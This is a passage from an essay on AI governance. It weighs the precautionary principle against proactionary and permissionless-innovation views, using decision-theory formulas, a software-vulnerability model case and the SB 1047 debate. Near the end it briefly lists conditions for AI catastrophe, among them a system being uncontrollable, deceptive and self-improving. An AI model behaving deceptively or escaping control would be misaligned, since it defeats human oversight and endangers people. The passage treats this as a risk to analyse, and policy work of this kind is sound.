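This reconciliation of the precautionary and innovation principles works only for their weak forms. Psychologists use the term "protected value" for something a person refuses to trade for any amount of anything else. Someone who regards every species as sacred, for instance, would not accept the extinction of one for any economic gain. Kaivanto finds protected values implicit in strong and super-strong precaution and in the most extreme versions of the innovation principle.

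In the formula, a protected value amounts to an infinite cost. If *M* is infinite, *F*/*M* is zero, so its logarithm and the cutoff are both minus infinity. The regulator must then restrict the technology whatever the test result, even if *d′* is large and the prior is one in a billion. If *F* is infinite, the regulator must permit everything. If both are infinite, *F*/*M* is undefined and the formula gives no answer.

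Treating an outcome as infinitely bad also violates the continuity axiom, a standard assumption of decision theory. The axiom requires that, for any good, middling and terrible outcomes, some gamble between the good and the terrible one be exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. People seem to accept this when they run a tiny risk of death by driving to a shop for something they could do without. If the terrible outcome is infinitely bad, no such gamble exists.

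Weak precaution can be strict even when extinction is treated as a finite loss. Suppose that human extinction is a million times worse than the cost of some measure. With *d′* = 1, the regulator should then adopt the measure at once if the prior probability of extinction is more than about one in 43,000. That is nearly as strict as the position of Taleb and colleagues, but here the threshold depends on the measure's cost. If the measure costs a thousand times as much, the prior has to be about 2.3%, and the case for adopting it at once again depends on the evidence.

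Kaivanto also thinks it is a mistake to set a fixed probability below which regulators ignore any risk. How small a probability the regulator can ignore depends on the two costs, on how well the science can distinguish harmful technologies from harmless ones, and on how often the regulator is willing to be surprised.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have a separate argument for precaution when decisions come in sequence and some cannot be undone. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when society will later learn more about the value of preserving it. Preserving the land keeps the option to develop it later, whereas development cannot be reversed. Preservation therefore has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value. The OECD, in its account of cost-benefit analysis, defines it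 as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The argument applies only when uncertainty, irreversibility and the prospect of learning are all present.

Releasing a model's parameters for anyone to download is irreversible, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Suppose that release would bring benefits of 100, including 10 in the first year, but has a 5% chance of also causing damage of 1,000. Releasing now is worth 100 − 50 = 50, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours it. Now suppose that a year of research would settle whether the model is harmful. A developer who waits loses the first year's 10 but releases only if the model is harmless, so waiting is worth 95% of 90, or 85.5. Without the research, waiting a year would be worth only 40. The information is therefore worth 45.5, and the developer gives up 10 in benefits to get it.

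Research is rarely certain to settle the question. If it had only a 10% chance of doing so, and the developer released the model anyway when it failed, waiting would be worth about 44.6, which is less than the value of releasing at once. Waiting is better only if the chance is above about 22%. Anyone who wants to delay a release on these grounds should therefore be able to say what the delay is for and how likely it is to produce an answer.

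Kaivanto fits the same idea into the signal-detection calculation by adding the lost option to the cost of a missed harm. The calculation also gives the value of better science. With a 5% prior probability of harm, and a missed harm costing ten times as much as a false alarm, the best decision without evidence has an expected cost of 0.5 false alarms. A test with *d′* = 1 cuts this to 0.40, and one with *d′* = 2 to 0.21. If the false alarm is a year-long halt whose cost builds up evenly, pausing to wait for the sharper test is worth it only if the test arrives within about ten weeks.

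Greater uncertainty does not always favour more caution now. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good whose consumption may cause damage later, while science gradually reveals how bad the damage is. They found that the prospect of learning leads to earlier prevention only under certain conditions. One is that people's prudence, their tendency to save more when the future looks riskier, is at least twice their aversion to risk. In the family of utility functions most common in economics, this requires a relative risk aversion of no more than one, and many economic models assume more. Gollier and Treich, in a book chapter on option value, concede that the rule "more uncertainty, so keep more flexibility" has a weak economic basis, because other effects can outweigh the value of flexibility.

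Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that Arrow and Fisher's original argument assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. But much of what is known about AI models comes from building and using them. If releasing the model in the example were the only way to find out whether it is harmful, the developer would learn nothing from a year's delay, and waiting would be worth 40 against 50 for releasing now. The argument for delay is therefore stronger for a full public release than for a halt to all research, since a developer can first learn a good deal from laboratory trials and a small group of users.

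The OECD points out that the costs of a policy may be irreversible too. A company that broke up its research teams during a halt might not be able to reassemble them, which gives a government some reason to try cheaper measures first.

Companies may not delay development even when the benefits to society would outweigh the costs. Gollier and Treich (2003) identify conditions under which the precautionary principle is an efficient guide, and explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. A developer that delays bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Weak precaution therefore probably needs the backing of a government or an agreement, even when the measures are cheap.

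### Disputed numbers

The obvious objection is that nobody knows what numbers to put in. Kaivanto accepts that opposing interest groups contest the numbers for the costs, the behaviour of the tests and the chance of surprise that a regulator should tolerate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the scientific debate on AI's dangers as unsettled, and adds that opponents of regulation use the uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for action. There appear to be no published estimates of *F*, *M* or *d′* for frontier models.

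The prior alone can change the answer. The table applies the formula, with *d′* = 1, to the year-long halt and the three-week package from the company's case. The top two rows use the chances of catastrophe reported for Amodei and Pichai, and the bottom row uses the one-in-a-thousand chance that Russell's multiple implies. These estimates are for AI in general, not a single training run, so they only illustrate the range.

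| Prior probability of harm | Cutoff for the year-long halt (1:10) | Cutoff for the three-week package (1:500) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −0.70 | −4.62 |
| 10% | 0.39 | −3.52 |
| 5% | 1.14 | −2.77 |
| 0.1% | 5.10 | 1.19 |

Suppose the trial with novices produces a score of 0.8, closer to the harmful average than to the harmless one. Only people in the top two rows would halt the training run for a year, although people in all four rows accept the same costs and the same test. Everyone in the top three rows would have adopted the cheap package before the trial began. Someone who starts at 0.1% would not adopt it on a score of 0.8, and would almost never agree to the halt, because that would require a score above 5.10, which only about one harmful model in 50,000 would reach.

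The disagreement over the cheap measure is much narrower than the disagreement over the halt, which is a practical reason to argue about particular measures before AI as a whole. The formula also helps two people find out what they disagree about. People who disagree about the prior need evidence about how AI could cause a catastrophe, while people who disagree about how much a halt would give up need estimates of what AI would otherwise deliver and how quickly. Better tests would help with either disagreement, because a high enough *d′* can overcome a large difference in priors.

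Better tests are hard to calibrate, though. A radiologist can learn what a tumour looks like from thousands of confirmed cases, but there are no confirmed cases of AI models that caused a catastrophe, so nobody can check how such a model would have scored. Developers also run many of the tests on their own products, and Kaivanto expects this kind of vested interest to lower *d′*. The bell curves are also assumed for convenience, and they matter most for the extreme scores that decide whether a regulator should act at once. A ratio such as 1:440 is best read as several hundred to one, provided the curves are accurate at the extremes.

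*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) reports the common criticism that precaution fails a cost-benefit test, but argues that such a test can support precaution in certain cases. It adds that researchers still have to work through specific settings. Kaivanto is more doubtful about applying the method to general-purpose models, because it needs a list of what could go wrong and what each measure would prevent, and the uses of such a model are too open-ended for anyone to complete the list. A regulator could still apply the formula to one danger and one measure at a time, as with the virology papers, but *M* would leave out every harm that nobody has thought of.

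## The objection that precaution is incoherent or paralysing

Kaivanto's formula can handle a precaution that does harm because it counts the harm as a cost. Strong precaution leaves costs out, which exposes it to the best-known criticism of the principle. If every option might cause serious harm, a rule against such options forbids them all. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this argument in the article *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and again in the book *Laws of Fear* (2005), which describes the principle as incoherent and potentially paralysing.

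### Risks on every side

Sunstein accepts weak precaution. He calls it a truism, though a useful one against companies that demand unambiguous proof of harm before they accept regulation. He objects to the strong version, under which a government must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. To keep this version from being absurd, he assumes that the risk must be shown to be scientifically plausible, but he sets a low threshold for plausibility.

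Regulation creates risks too. Sometimes it takes away a benefit that would have saved lives. Long testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but some people die waiting for good ones. Regulation can also push people towards a dangerous substitute, as when a country gives up nuclear power and burns more coal. Sunstein's most detailed example is a proposal to cut the American limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. It would have cost over $200 million and saved between five and 112 lives a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would close some local water companies, and that their customers would dig wells containing even more arsenic.

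If a strict limit and a lax one both carry a plausible risk of death, a rule that forbids plausible risks of death forbids both, along with every limit in between. Sunstein therefore objects that the precautionary principle gives no direction, not that it gives bad direction.

Suppose a company has trained a model that finds flaws in widely used software and writes working attacks on them. If the company releases the model to everyone, criminals can use it against hospitals and power stations before anyone repairs the flaws. If it withholds the model, the people who maintain the software lose their best tool for finding flaws, and attackers who build or steal a similar model will meet weaker defences. This is a risk-risk tradeoff, a choice in which reducing one risk raises another. The company could try a staged release, in which it releases the model in steps and watches what happens between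 them, perhaps starting with the maintainers of the most important software. But one of them could leak the model, and everybody outside the group would stay exposed. Each option could plausibly end in deaths, so strong precaution, as Sunstein reads it, forbids them all.

Many people would still feel that the principle clearly favours holding the model back. Sunstein argues that this is because they notice only some of the risks. People mind losses more than missed gains, and an attack made with the released model looks like a loss, while a repair that never happens looks like a missed gain. They also judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. An attack traced to a named model would be news, but a break-in that an unreleased model would have prevented would look like any other break-in. A developer who wants to release the model can be just as selective by thinking only about defenders,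 and can then claim that release is the cautious choice.

Sunstein's argument does not fully answer one reply. The Wingspread wording puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, and withholding a model is hardly an activity. On that reading, the principle is not paralysing, because the model stays unreleased until the company shows that release is acceptably safe. Sachs (2011), who defends strong precaution, likewise argues from American law on toxic chemicals that it is not a vague abstraction. But the burden of proof settles the software case only by ignoring the harm from withholding the model. Its defenders need a reason to treat that harm as less important than the harm from release. They might say that a company bears more blame for arming a criminal than for failing to help a victim, or that it cannot undo a release. Both reasons are respectable, but defenders have to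 argue for them rather than rely on "better safe than sorry".

### When a bare possibility is enough

The philosopher Neil Manson, whose three-part analysis of the principle Steel adopted, found a different problem in versions that require very little evidence. The version he calls the "catastrophe principle" demands a remedy whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs any sacrifice. A standard reply is that there might instead be a god who rewards doubters and punishes believers, in which case the same reasoning supports doubt.

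Such pairs are easy to construct in the software case. Somebody might use the released model to break into a missile-warning system and start a nuclear war, but a withheld model might have found a flaw that would otherwise start one. If the bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to require precaution, the company must both withhold the model and release it.

Manson's argument needs no evidence of harm, so requiring some evidence would block it. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002) give roughly this answer in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* to critics who call the principle absolutist. They could find no authoritative version that demands precautions without any evidence of a hazard. They recommend either stating an evidential trigger, the minimum evidence of harm needed before anyone may invoke precaution, or setting a probability below which regulators ignore a risk.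 A cautious regulator would set that probability lower than others do, and would need to know only whether a risk exceeds it, not exactly how large the risk is. Both stories about nuclear war would probably fall below any reasonable threshold.

The evidential trigger would not exclude the ordinary risks in the software case. Criminals do attack hospitals and defenders do need to find flaws, so Sunstein's problem remains. Sandin and colleagues also answer the charge that precaution increases risk-taking. They argue that this happens only when people frame a decision too narrowly, and that any decision rule goes wrong in the same way. The point is fair, but a wider frame brings the two risks into conflict. Once the company counts both, a rule of the form "if there is an uncertain threat, action is mandatory" requires it to act against each.

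Their own analysis contains an answer to this objection. They say that a usable version of the principle must specify the type of hazard, the level of evidence, the type of measure, and whether the measure is mandatory or merely permitted. If a plausible threat only permits a government to restrict a technology, two opposed threats create no contradiction. The government may restrict the model or leave it alone, and must choose on other grounds.

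The Rio text avoids the objection in another way. Sandin and colleagues read it as a rule about which arguments are valid, since it only stops people from citing scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay protective measures. Both sides in the software case can follow this rule at once. The company could not defend an unrestricted release by saying that nobody has proved criminals would use the model, and its critics could not dismiss the danger of withholding it by saying that nobody has proved defenders need it.

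The remaining charges are that the principle is vague, rests on value judgements and is unscientific. Sandin and colleagues concede that it is less well defined than rules backed by a long history of court cases and official guidance, but think more precise wording would fix this. They answer the other two charges by saying that every decision rule relies on values and on more than science.

### Peterson's impossibility theorem

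Four years later one of the five co-authors, Martin Peterson, argued that no version of the principle could reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, proved two theorems to that effect. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains the more powerful one, which shows that four conditions cannot all hold together:

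- **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to lead to an equally bad fatal outcome, and the risk is not negligible, choose the other act.
- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever the world is like, do not prefer the other.
- **Total order.** The decision-maker can rank any two acts, and the rankings never go round in a circle.
- **The Archimedean condition.** If an act's good results become somewhat less good, some reduction in the likelihood of its fatal result makes up for this exactly.

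"Fatal" here means only that an outcome is worse than some cut-off, and the likelihoods can be verbal, such as "not very likely".

The main conflict is between the first and last conditions. A restricted release of the AI model would be less useful than an open release but also less likely to end in disaster. Under the Archimedean condition, some reduction in risk would exactly balance the lost usefulness, making the two releases equally good. Under the precaution condition, the restricted release is better whenever the difference in risk is large enough to count, however useful the open one is. Peterson keeps the other conditions and gives up precaution as a rule for choosing actions. Boyer-Kassem notes that Peterson still allows precaution to guide beliefs, or to set general requirements for how people make decisions.

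Boyer-Kassem would reject the Archimedean condition instead. Anyone who thinks that some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to offset has already denied it, so the theorem does not show that they contradict themselves. The drawback is the refusal to trade that Kaivanto found in protected values. But a person who refuses to trade deaths for benefits can still compare one risk of death with another, and the software case mostly requires that comparison.

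He also objects that Peterson's precaution condition considers only the most likely route to disaster. Suppose that openly releasing a model has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophic attack by a single route, and that withholding it has ten separate routes to an equally bad one, each with a 1% chance, of which at most one can happen. Peterson's condition compares the 3% with a single 1%, so it recommends withholding if 3% counts as "sufficiently more likely" than 1%. But the total risk is 10% if the company withholds the model and 3% if it releases it, so no sensible advocate of precaution would withhold it.

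His remaining objection is that the theorem applies only when people can list all the possible outcomes. Many writers think precaution matters most when people can't do this, as with the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer. The same point applies to AI if Vredenburgh is right to suspect, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, that many people in the debate have too narrow an idea of how AI could threaten humanity.

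Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, correctly replied that Boyer-Kassem had not questioned the theorem's logic, but Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, stood by his objections to its premises. The theorem is a problem for anyone who wants to give avoiding catastrophe absolute priority and also weigh costs. Weak precaution gives up absolute priority. Because it calls only for cost-effective measures, it can accept a slightly higher risk when the safer option costs far too much, so it does not imply Peterson's precaution condition.

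### Ranking bad outcomes instead of forbidding them

When every option is dangerous, a rule that forbids dangerous options excludes them all, but a rule that ranks options can still choose among them. The maximin rule picks the option with the least bad worst case. Minimax regret compares each option with the best choice in the same circumstances and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. The table applies both rules to the software case, with invented figures for the harm.

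| | Attackers have no similar model | Attackers already have one | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | −100 | −10 | −100 | 100 |
| Withhold | 0 | −100 | −100 | 90 |
| Maintainers first | −10 | −30 | −30 | 20 |

Maximin does not settle whether to release the model to everyone or withhold it, but both maximin and minimax regret rank giving it to maintainers first above those two options. The rules can disagree in other cases, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute over which one is precautionary. Chisholm and Clarke favour minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits, while Hansson favours maximin because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome.

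Maximin is a poor rule for general use. It would choose an option that pays 7 or 6 over one that pays 15 or 5, even if the 5 were very unlikely. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricted it in 2006, using conditions he adapted from John Rawls's theory of justice. Decision-makers should follow maximin only when:

- they have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
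- the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. For someone who doesn't know the odds, the extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

Withholding the software model could turn out as badly as releasing it. Unlike the slap on the wrist, it guarantees no acceptable minimum, so Gardiner's principle does not recommend it. Giving the model to maintainers first comes closer to meeting his conditions, but the second condition is hard to meet because hospitals and small firms outside the group would care a great deal about the benefits they missed. They would lose less if the company widened access after three months, which would make the condition easier to meet. Gardiner avoids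 paralysis because his principle makes no recommendation in many cases. That is a sensible limit as long as nobody treats the lack of a recommendation as permission.

Steel answers the objection by including a consistency requirement in proportionality, under which a version of the principle cannot justify a measure that it would also condemn. Among the measures that pass, he prefers the less burdensome. One version he considers says that people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which it could lead to catastrophe. That version cannot support withholding the software model permanently, because there is also a plausible mechanism by which withholding it leads to catastrophe. It can support the maintainers-first plan if nobody can describe such a mechanism for that plan, and a three-month first stage would then be better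 than a year-long one that was no safer.

However, a leak from one of the maintainers might count as such a mechanism, and then no measure passes Steel's test. The regulator would have to change the version of the principle, perhaps by demanding trial results instead of a plausible story. Two regulators could change it in different ways and reach opposite measures, each of them consistently. The test does rule out judging the danger of release by a low standard of evidence and the danger of withholding by a high one, which is the selective attention Sunstein complained about.

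### Sunstein on catastrophe and AI

Sunstein never opposed all precaution against disaster. According to America's *Laws of Fear*, a hostile review of his book, his own remedies included an anti-catastrophe principle. His most recent treatment, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), names AI as a possible example of Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of AI causing "horrific harm" within fifty years is 10% or 60%. He suggests that maximin might support a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle in such situations.

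He considers several objections to using maximin this way. Economists often say that it assumes infinite risk aversion, but he replies that this objection assumes known probabilities, and in these cases nobody knows them. He gives more weight to the objection that true Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators can usually say at least that a probability lies within some range, and then they may not need maximin. For example, if a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it even without knowing where in that range the benefits fall.

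He also gives more weight than Gardiner does to what maximin would sacrifice. Removing a catastrophic danger is obviously right when it costs almost nothing, but real precautions are expensive, and eliminating the worst cases for AI would mean giving up "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. A society that spent heavily to prevent every catastrophe it could not assign a probability to might have nothing left to deal with bad outcomes it knows to be 90% likely.

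Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the gains are not hugely different and the losses from caution are not extreme. On the invented figures, releasing the software model and withholding it have equally bad worst cases, so his principle does not favour either. It gives some support to the maintainers-first plan, whose worst case is much milder. When there is a genuine risk of catastrophe, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks it reasonable to take strong protective measures, including against AI. He adds that decision theory cannot settle the hardest cases, which need judgement.

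Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, goes further and calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits maximin. He was answering the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, who think that estimates of extinction risk are too uncertain to justify restricting people's freedom. Tokson replies that governments already act on risks they cannot quantify, such as pandemics. He accepts that regulation could be wrong if it blocked benefits larger than the harms. But he compares regulation mainly with waiting, and does not consider whether a rule might itself create a catastrophic risk, which is the question Sunstein's original argument raises. This omission may not matter much for the measure Tokson had in mind, California's proposed SB 1047, because the basic safety requirements it would have set for developers of frontier models would rarely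 leave defenders without a tool.

### Which versions survive

The objection defeats any version that requires people to avoid every option that could lead to catastrophe, whether the evidence is a bare possibility or a plausible mechanism. Super-strong precaution is the most vulnerable because it requires proof that no damage will occur, and in the software case nobody could give that proof for either releasing or withholding the model. Its defenders can get an answer from it by applying it only to new activities, but then they ignore the harm that restriction does.

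Strong precaution survives the objection as a rule about who must prove what. Its defenders must then show, in each area where they apply it, that holding back is usually the less dangerous mistake. Weak precaution and the restricted principles of Gardiner, Steel and Sunstein survive unchanged, but they leave many disputed cases undecided.

The software model is an unusually hard case for precaution because the worst outcomes of building it and of not building it are so similar. A system that might permanently disempower humanity is an easier case if the worst result of not building it is that people go without its benefits. The worst outcomes are then far apart, and the main remaining obstacle to precaution is how much people would lose by waiting. But if a halt could itself lead to a catastrophe on the same scale, as some critics claim, precaution faces the same problem as it does with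 the software model. The case for halting frontier AI therefore depends on evidence about what a halt would do, not on logic alone.

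## The case for the proactionary principle and permissionless innovation

If holding back a technology can also do serious harm, it is not obvious why the people who want to proceed should have to prove their case first. Several writers on technology would instead put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict it. These writers disagree about how strong the case for a restriction must be and who should pay when something goes wrong, though critics often treat them as a single camp.

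### More's ten rules

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004, after a summit of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation whose members wanted to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. Fuller (2014), in *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, describes it as a response to George W. Bush's Bioethics Council, which had recommended suspending federal funding for stem cell research. More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, a draft for public comment, listed seven factors for decision-makers to weigh. In the revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he promised nine rules and listed ten:

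- Freedom to innovate: whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof.
- Objectivity: use an explicit procedure, available science and disinterested experts.
- Comprehensiveness: consider every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and count lost opportunities as costs.
- Openness: take input from everyone the decision might affect.
- Simplicity: use methods no more complex than necessary.
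- Triage: deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones.
- Symmetrical treatment: judge technological risks on the same basis as natural ones.
- Proportionality: consider a restriction only if the harm is both significantly probable and severe, discount harm that people could adapt to, and match the measure to what remains.
- Prioritisation: put human life before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones.
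- Renewal: set a date for looking at the decision again.

Defenders of precaution could accept much of the proactionary principle, since the Wingspread statement and the European Commission's guidelines have similar rules on openness, alternatives, proportionality and revision. The main differences are the burden of proof and the triage rule, under which money and attention go to known dangers first.

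More's most original complaint draws on the common law, which holds people liable for injuries in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He compares a precautionary ban to a preliminary injunction, an order to stop an activity before trial, except that no court hears the case and nobody is held responsible for the harm the ban causes. He would deal with most side effects through compensation and repair instead of prohibition. He also claims that precaution, widely applied in the past, would have prevented chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays. That may be true of the version he quotes, which forbids any technology until science proves it harmless. It is much less convincing for the weaker version in the Rio text, which would have allowed chlorination with some monitoring.

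More's rules do not give a clear verdict on the company that is about to train its largest model. A year-long halt would almost certainly fail under them, because its proponents would have to show that the danger is probable, and biologists disagree about that. The three-week package of testing, filtering and security is a closer call. An epidemic would be severe, and few people could adapt to it, so the harm would be discounted only slightly. It would also be irreversible, which raises its priority, but it is distant and uncertain, which lowers it. More lists immediacy and certainty ahead of irreversibility but does not explain how much each should count against the others.

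### Fuller and Lipinska's gambler

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, and Veronika Lipinska turned the principle into a political programme in their 2014 book *The Proactionary Imperative*. In a review with the same title, David and Meredith summarise the book as claiming a "right" of citizens to liberate science from policies that put avoiding harm above possible benefits.

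Fuller pictures humanity as an experienced gambler who keeps raising the stakes, loses only what it can afford, and uses each loss to guide the next bet. He wants a strong state to share out the gains and losses, whereas More distrusts government agencies. This state would encourage risky experiments, monitor and publicise the results, and compensate the people they hurt. It would also use taxation to spread the benefits across society, as Pedersen explains in *Who Should Govern the Welfare State 2.0?* (2013).

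In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller gives precaution a limited role. Innovation would be the general rule and precaution a "side constraint", and those who want to enforce precaution in a specific case would bear the burden of proof. He thinks laboratory trials and simulations provide only a map, and that combinations of new technologies need testing in the real world.

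That is a serious point about frontier models, because their developers often learn what users can do with them only after release. But Fuller also measures progress by how freely and knowingly people accept greater risk, and most of the people a dangerous model might harm have not accepted that risk. Many have never used one. Compensation also can't help people who die. Fuller responds that the value of a life lies partly in the legacy it leaves, but few people outside transhumanism are likely to find that reassuring.

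### Thierer's default

Permissionless innovation means that, by default, people may try new technology without prior approval and society deals with harms as they appear. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer argued for it in a book of that name. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he applies it to AI and treats the proactionary principle as another name for it.

Thierer's central argument is that precautionary rules prevent learning. Engineers improve a product by finding out how it fails, and they lose that information when a rule forbids trying the product until someone proves it safe. Such a rule can also miss the real danger, because officials write it before anybody has seen which problems occur. Thierer adds that governments rarely correct their own mistakes, citing a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte which found that agencies had never updated 68% of American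 federal regulations. He therefore prefers remedies that operate after the fact, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law.

He does accept precaution in some cases. He writes that the strictest controls are justified when harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". How strict this test is depends on whether a harm must meet one of these criteria or most of them. If one is enough, many ordinary machines would qualify because they threaten life and limb. If most are required, extinction caused by AI would probably not qualify, because nobody has shown it to be immediate or highly probable. His examples suggest that one is enough, since he thinks autonomous weapons already qualify and some police profiling software may.

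| | Who must make the case | What justifies a restriction | Who deals with the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More | Whoever would restrict | Significant probability and severity together; the measure must be proportionate | Creators and users, through liability and insurance |
| Fuller and Lipinska | Whoever would enforce precaution in a given case | A specific exception to a general rule in favour of innovation | The state, through compensation and taxation |
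| Thierer | Whoever would restrict, with a full analysis of risks and benefits | A compelling case that the harm is serious | Courts and existing regulators |

### The innovation principle in Washington and Brussels

The most detailed application of these ideas to AI before chatbots became popular is *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington. It argues for an "innovation principle", which holds that governments should encourage most innovations because they are beneficial and pose modest, reversible risks. Governments should regulate case by case where markets, lawsuits and existing law will not be enough, according to the paper.

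The paper criticises eleven policies or proposals. Some would ban a use of AI, such as facial recognition by the police. Others would require prior approval, for example from a national board that reviews important algorithms, and the rest would impose conditions, such as a right to human review of automated decisions. Most of the paper's ten charges concern lost benefits: slower development, less innovation, less accurate systems, lower growth, higher prices and fewer products. The tenth is that a country that slows its use of AI will lose ground to China in trade and defence.

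Some of the examples are persuasive. New York required companies to pay for police supervision whenever they tested a self-driving car, and very little testing took place there. Google blocked people in Illinois and Texas from an app that matched their faces to famous paintings because of those states' biometric data laws. In a test on confidentiality agreements, an AI system found risks with 94% accuracy in 26 seconds, while lawyers averaged 85% and took 92 minutes. ITIF argues that requiring human review would lose much of that advantage.

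These cases show that restrictions have drawbacks, but not that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, because ITIF rarely estimates what the restrictions prevented. ITIF also praises California for requiring a driver behind the wheel during tests in 2014 and allowing driverless cars in 2018, after the technology had improved. It calls this logical regulation, but the approach is hard to distinguish from weak precaution.

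ITIF and Thierer also disagree about which technologies warrant precaution. ITIF counts a ban on lethal autonomous weapons among the eleven policies it considers unwise, partly because it would slow research with civilian uses, whereas Thierer thinks precaution is the right default for these weapons. ITIF makes its own exception for nuclear power, where "the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic".

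The European Union's innovation principle is a separate, milder idea, which Kaivanto reconciled with weak precaution. The European Risk Forum, an industry-funded think tank in Brussels, promoted it, and in 2013 the heads of a dozen large companies wrote to EU leaders asking them to adopt it. Its origin is a reason to watch how companies use it, although officials following the principle need only consider how a new rule would affect innovation.

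### Applying the view to frontier models

All eleven of ITIF's examples concern uses of AI, not the training of a general-purpose model. ITIF would also hold the operator, whoever deploys the system, responsible rather than the developer. That makes sense for a bank that uses software to decide on loans, because the bank can check the decisions. It makes less sense for a frontier model, because the bank cannot find out what else the model could help a criminal do. When a developer uses a model within its own company, it is also the operator.

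Thierer applied the argument to frontier models when California considered SB 1047. *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress*, published by his think tank, the R Street Institute, reports his objection that the bill would create a new state division with "sweeping powers" over advanced AI. He wanted regulators to treat algorithms as "innocent until proven guilty" and rely on actual evidence of harm, using product liability and other existing law. The piece also claims that a developer could face criminal penalties if somebody else misused its model, which overstates the bill. The criminal provision in the early drafts covered perjury in a developer's safety statements. Legislators removed that provision and the new division before passing the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. SB 1047 also did not require a licence to train a model, so it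 was closer to weak precaution than to Wingspread.

In May 2025 Thierer told a House subcommittee that Congress should pause state regulation of AI while it worked out a national policy. The House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules that month, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Such a pause completely reverses the burden of proof, because a state could not restrict AI even if it had good evidence of harm.

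Other writers with similar sympathies focus on how people use the models. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that regulators designed precautionary risk management for an older kind of AI, and recommends case-based rules for specific applications of systems such as ChatGPT.

More set out his position on AI in a 2023 essay and defended it in the comments on *The rise of AI*, by the futurist David Wood (2023). He denied wanting AI as fast as possible with no safety measures. He wrote that his proposals would slow development compared with doing nothing, because they would make both creators and users of AI liable for harm through existing law and insurance. He most opposes a central department of AI. He expects the companies it regulates to capture it, and he cites the American nuclear regulator as a classic case of harmful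 regulation.

### When correction comes too late

Dealing with harms as they appear works well when the harms are visible, limited in size and reversible. A chatbot that misstates a shop's refund policy meets all three conditions. Customers complain, the shop pays them, and the developer fixes the fault. Requiring proof of safety in advance would cost more than these mistakes do.

Each condition can fail, as the first did with asbestos. A harm can also cost far more than the company that causes it is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer worth $200 billion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. Society's expected loss is $200 billion, but the developer's is only $2 billion because it can lose no more than it is worth. The threat of lawsuits therefore gives it a reason to spend only a hundredth of what prevention could be worth. Compulsory insurance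 would help with smaller disasters, but no insurer could pay a claim of that size. A recall, one of More's remedies, works for a model on the developer's own computers but not for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

Wood objects to More by drawing the same distinction between harm and ruin as Taleb and colleagues. Proponents have several answers to this objection.

One claim is that AI is very unlikely to cause ruin. More's essay quoted a list of eight conditions that must all hold before AI causes a catastrophe, including that the system is uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If each had an independent probability of 50%, the chance of all eight would be about 0.4%. Wood replies that there are many routes to catastrophe, so their probabilities add up. More conceded that adding makes sense across the full range of AI risks, and said he had been uneasy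 about multiplying. He still thinks a list of obstacles is mostly the right way to assess the AI doom scenario. Even there, the result depends heavily on the probabilities assigned. If each condition were 90% likely once the earlier ones held, the chance of all eight would be about 43%.

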